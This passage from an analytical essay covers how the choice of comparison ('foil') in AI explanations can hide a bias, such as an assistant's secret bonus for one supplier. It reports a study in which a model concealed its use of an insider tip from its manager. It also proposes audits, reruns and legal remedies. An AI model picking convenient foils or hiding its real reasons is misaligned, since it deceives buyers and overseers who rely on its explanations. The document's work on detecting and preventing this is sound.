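Offer A has a quality of 7, a price of 6, and the bonus of 3 for coming from S. The next table shows explanations of its score using three sets of reference offers, each with an average price of 6.

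| Reference offers | Quality | Price | Supplier | A's lead over the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier offers from S, average quality 5 | +4 | 0 | 0 | +4 |
| Offers from other suppliers, average quality 7 | 0 | 0 | +3 | +3 |
| Equal numbers of both | +2 | 0 | +1.5 | +3.5 |

The supplier appears to have had no influence on A's score if the vendor uses S's earlier offers as the reference, and to have been the only influence if the vendor uses offers from other suppliers. Both calculations are correct, but the first explains why A scores higher than S's usual offers, and the second explains why it scores higher than its competitors. A buyer who sees only a chart headed "Reasons for this recommendation" can't tell which comparison it shows.

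Bordt and colleagues give an example with two population groups, which one can imagine as men and women applying for credit. They explained the same model's output for the same member of the first group twice, using different reference cases. The explanation attributed the output almost entirely to one feature when the reference cases came only from that person's group, and almost entirely to the other feature when they came from the whole dataset.

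When several models predict about equally well but have differently shaped decision boundaries, the creator of a system can also influence its explanations by choosing between them. On the German credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactual explanations that worked for one model also worked for another that had made the same decision. Bordt and colleagues also cite research showing that a system's creator can rig some explanation methods.

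### Deliberate manipulation and innocent error

A badly chosen foil doesn't prove that anyone meant to mislead. The explainer may have misread the question, and a vendor may have used S's earlier offers as a reference because it had no others.

Language models can misread questions innocently. In the study by Besch and Gerstenberg, all four models sometimes missed the foil that most people chose, although they had nothing to gain from any answer. Mistral-7B tended to choose foils that it had rated as less similar to what happened (a slope of −0.38, with a 95% credible interval from −0.61 to −0.15). An evasive explainer might also prefer remote foils, so an overseer can't infer evasion from a remote foil alone.

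The evidence for deliberate manipulation is less direct. A randomised trial described by the MIT Media Lab found that deceptive explanations from a language model could be more persuasive than honest ones, but this doesn't show how often models give deceptive explanations unprompted. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a review of research on AI scheming, finds good evidence that models deceive when instructed to and some evidence that they do so spontaneously. In one experiment it describes, a model managing a share portfolio came under pressure to perform and received an insider tip. When it later had to report a trade to its manager, it sometimes reasoned that it could not admit to using the tip and had to avoid raising suspicion.

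The model in that experiment hid the real reason for a choice, as a convenient foil would. But the scenario was fictional and put the model under unusual pressure. The model also did not need to choose a foil to conceal the tip, and the booking agent did not need to choose one to deny its confidential instruction.

Researchers could test for convenient foils by training one copy of a model to favour S and leaving another copy unbiased. They would choose menus of offers on which both copies recommend the same offer, A, then ask each copy "Why A?" and record which offer it compares with A. If the biased copy chose weak offers or other offers from S more often than the unbiased copy did, its bias would be affecting its choice of foil. This wouldn't show intent, because training might have produced the habit without any plan to conceal, but the habit matters more than the intent to an overseer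 deciding whether to rely on the explanations.

### Remedies

The easiest remedy is to make the assistant name the foil it assumed, as in "Compared with C, A is of better quality." If the assistant has innocently misread the question, the buyer can see this at once and ask again. RADAR-X has a similar safeguard against speech recognition errors: it shows the user a transcript of a spoken foil and asks for confirmation before using it. Naming the foil helps less when the assistant picks a weak one to favour A, because a buyer who doesn't know the other offers won't realise that C was weak. An overseer who collects many such answers can see whether the assistant keeps comparing S's offers with the worst alternative and everyone else's with the runner-up, even if every answer is true.

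The auditor can also fix the foil before seeing any answer. She might adopt the rule that the foil is always the best rejected offer according to the declared formula. In the worked example, this rule selects B, the offer that exposes the bonus. It stops the assistant from choosing, and it also restrains the auditor, who might otherwise try foils until one of them seemed incriminating. If she runs 20 independent tests on an honest assistant, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is

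1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.64

The rule takes almost no effort to apply, but it requires a declared formula and can miss a bias that shows up only against another kind of offer. A vendor that learns the rule can also prepare the assistant for that comparison.

Nobody can prepare for a specific foil if the auditor draws it at random after the assistant has made its choice. A random foil also reveals nothing about her suspicions. The disadvantage is that most foils may be uninformative. If only two of ten rejected offers would expose the bonus, a single random foil has a 20% chance of being one of them. Three different foils raise the chance to

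1 − (8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8) ≈ 0.53

and five raise it to 0.78. Asking about all ten makes it certain that the question is asked, though not that the answer is true. Several answers are also harder to fake than one. If the assistant says that quality decided the matter against one offer, it has to explain why quality didn't count against A when the foil was better. The price is a longer explanation, which few buyers would read, and no number of foils helps if none of the available offers would expose the bias.

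An independent party could choose the foils or the reference cases instead. This addresses the vendor's conflict of interest, which the other remedies leave in place if the vendor runs them. Bordt and colleagues recommend that an outside examiner test a system with a reference dataset she chooses. She needs time, money and access, and she may know less than the buyer about which alternatives were realistic. If the vendor pays her, she may also want to please it. Her independence doesn't make the assistant's answers more truthful, and her foils can reveal what she suspects, just as the buyer's can.

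Rerunning the model is the only one of these remedies that tests the assistant's answer. If the assistant says that A beat a cheaper offer on quality, the auditor can raise that offer's quality to A's level, just as she added the missing guarantee to B's offer, and see whether the assistant switches. This can make even a clearly worse foil revealing. Matching the quality doesn't help if the foil also comes from S, because the bonus still counts equally for both offers. She would have to change the supplier's name instead.

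Bordt and colleagues go further and argue that reruns make explanations redundant. An examiner has to be able to query the model even to check whether an explanation is consistent with it, and if she can query it, she can look for discrimination directly. This argument is persuasive about proof. An explanation might still suggest what to test, but an explainer with something to hide would point her towards tests it expects to pass. Another limit of reruns is that an ordinary buyer or loan applicant usually can't run them.

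Applicants without such access might pool the decisions and explanations they have received, a more limited form of querying that Bordt and colleagues mention. Pooling would also strengthen the explainer's incentive to be truthful, because a false or evasive explanation carries little risk in a single exchange but can damage trust when the same people keep comparing answers.

### Legal duties to explain

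Under *Article 86* of the European Union's AI Act, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, people can ask for an explanation when an organisation makes a decision about them based on certain high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then give them "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Choosing suppliers for a company is not among the listed uses, so the article wouldn't cover the purchasing assistant.

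Article 86 does not mention a comparison or specify who chooses one. Since the organisation that made the decision also writes the explanation, it will normally choose the foil. A rejected applicant can ask why somebody else got the job, but the article does not expressly oblige the employer to make that comparison.

It is unclear whether anyone can rely on the right in Article 86 before 2 December 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives 2 August 2026 as the Act's general date of application. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, did not postpone Article 86, but it did postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk. For the uses covered by the article, those rules now apply from 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by that date come under the rules for high-risk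 systems only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

People may have a similar right under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, reports that the EU's Court of Justice has recognised a genuine right to an explanation of automated decisions, in a case about a woman whom an algorithm had rated too financially unreliable for a phone contract. BEUC argues that explanations under Article 86 should likewise be good enough to let people recognise a violation of their rights and complain about it. It wants official guidelines to say so, but its recommendations do not address who should choose the comparison. Still, if an explanation has to enable someone to detect discrimination, one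 that compares a rejected woman only with other women would arguably fall short.

Regulators have stronger powers than individuals. Under the amended Act, the EU's AI Office can order operators of the systems it supervises to explain those systems and provide access to them, and it can appoint independent experts and auditors. With that access, it could choose its own foils and rerun the system. Operators also risk fines for giving the office incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, which might include a true answer about a convenient foil.
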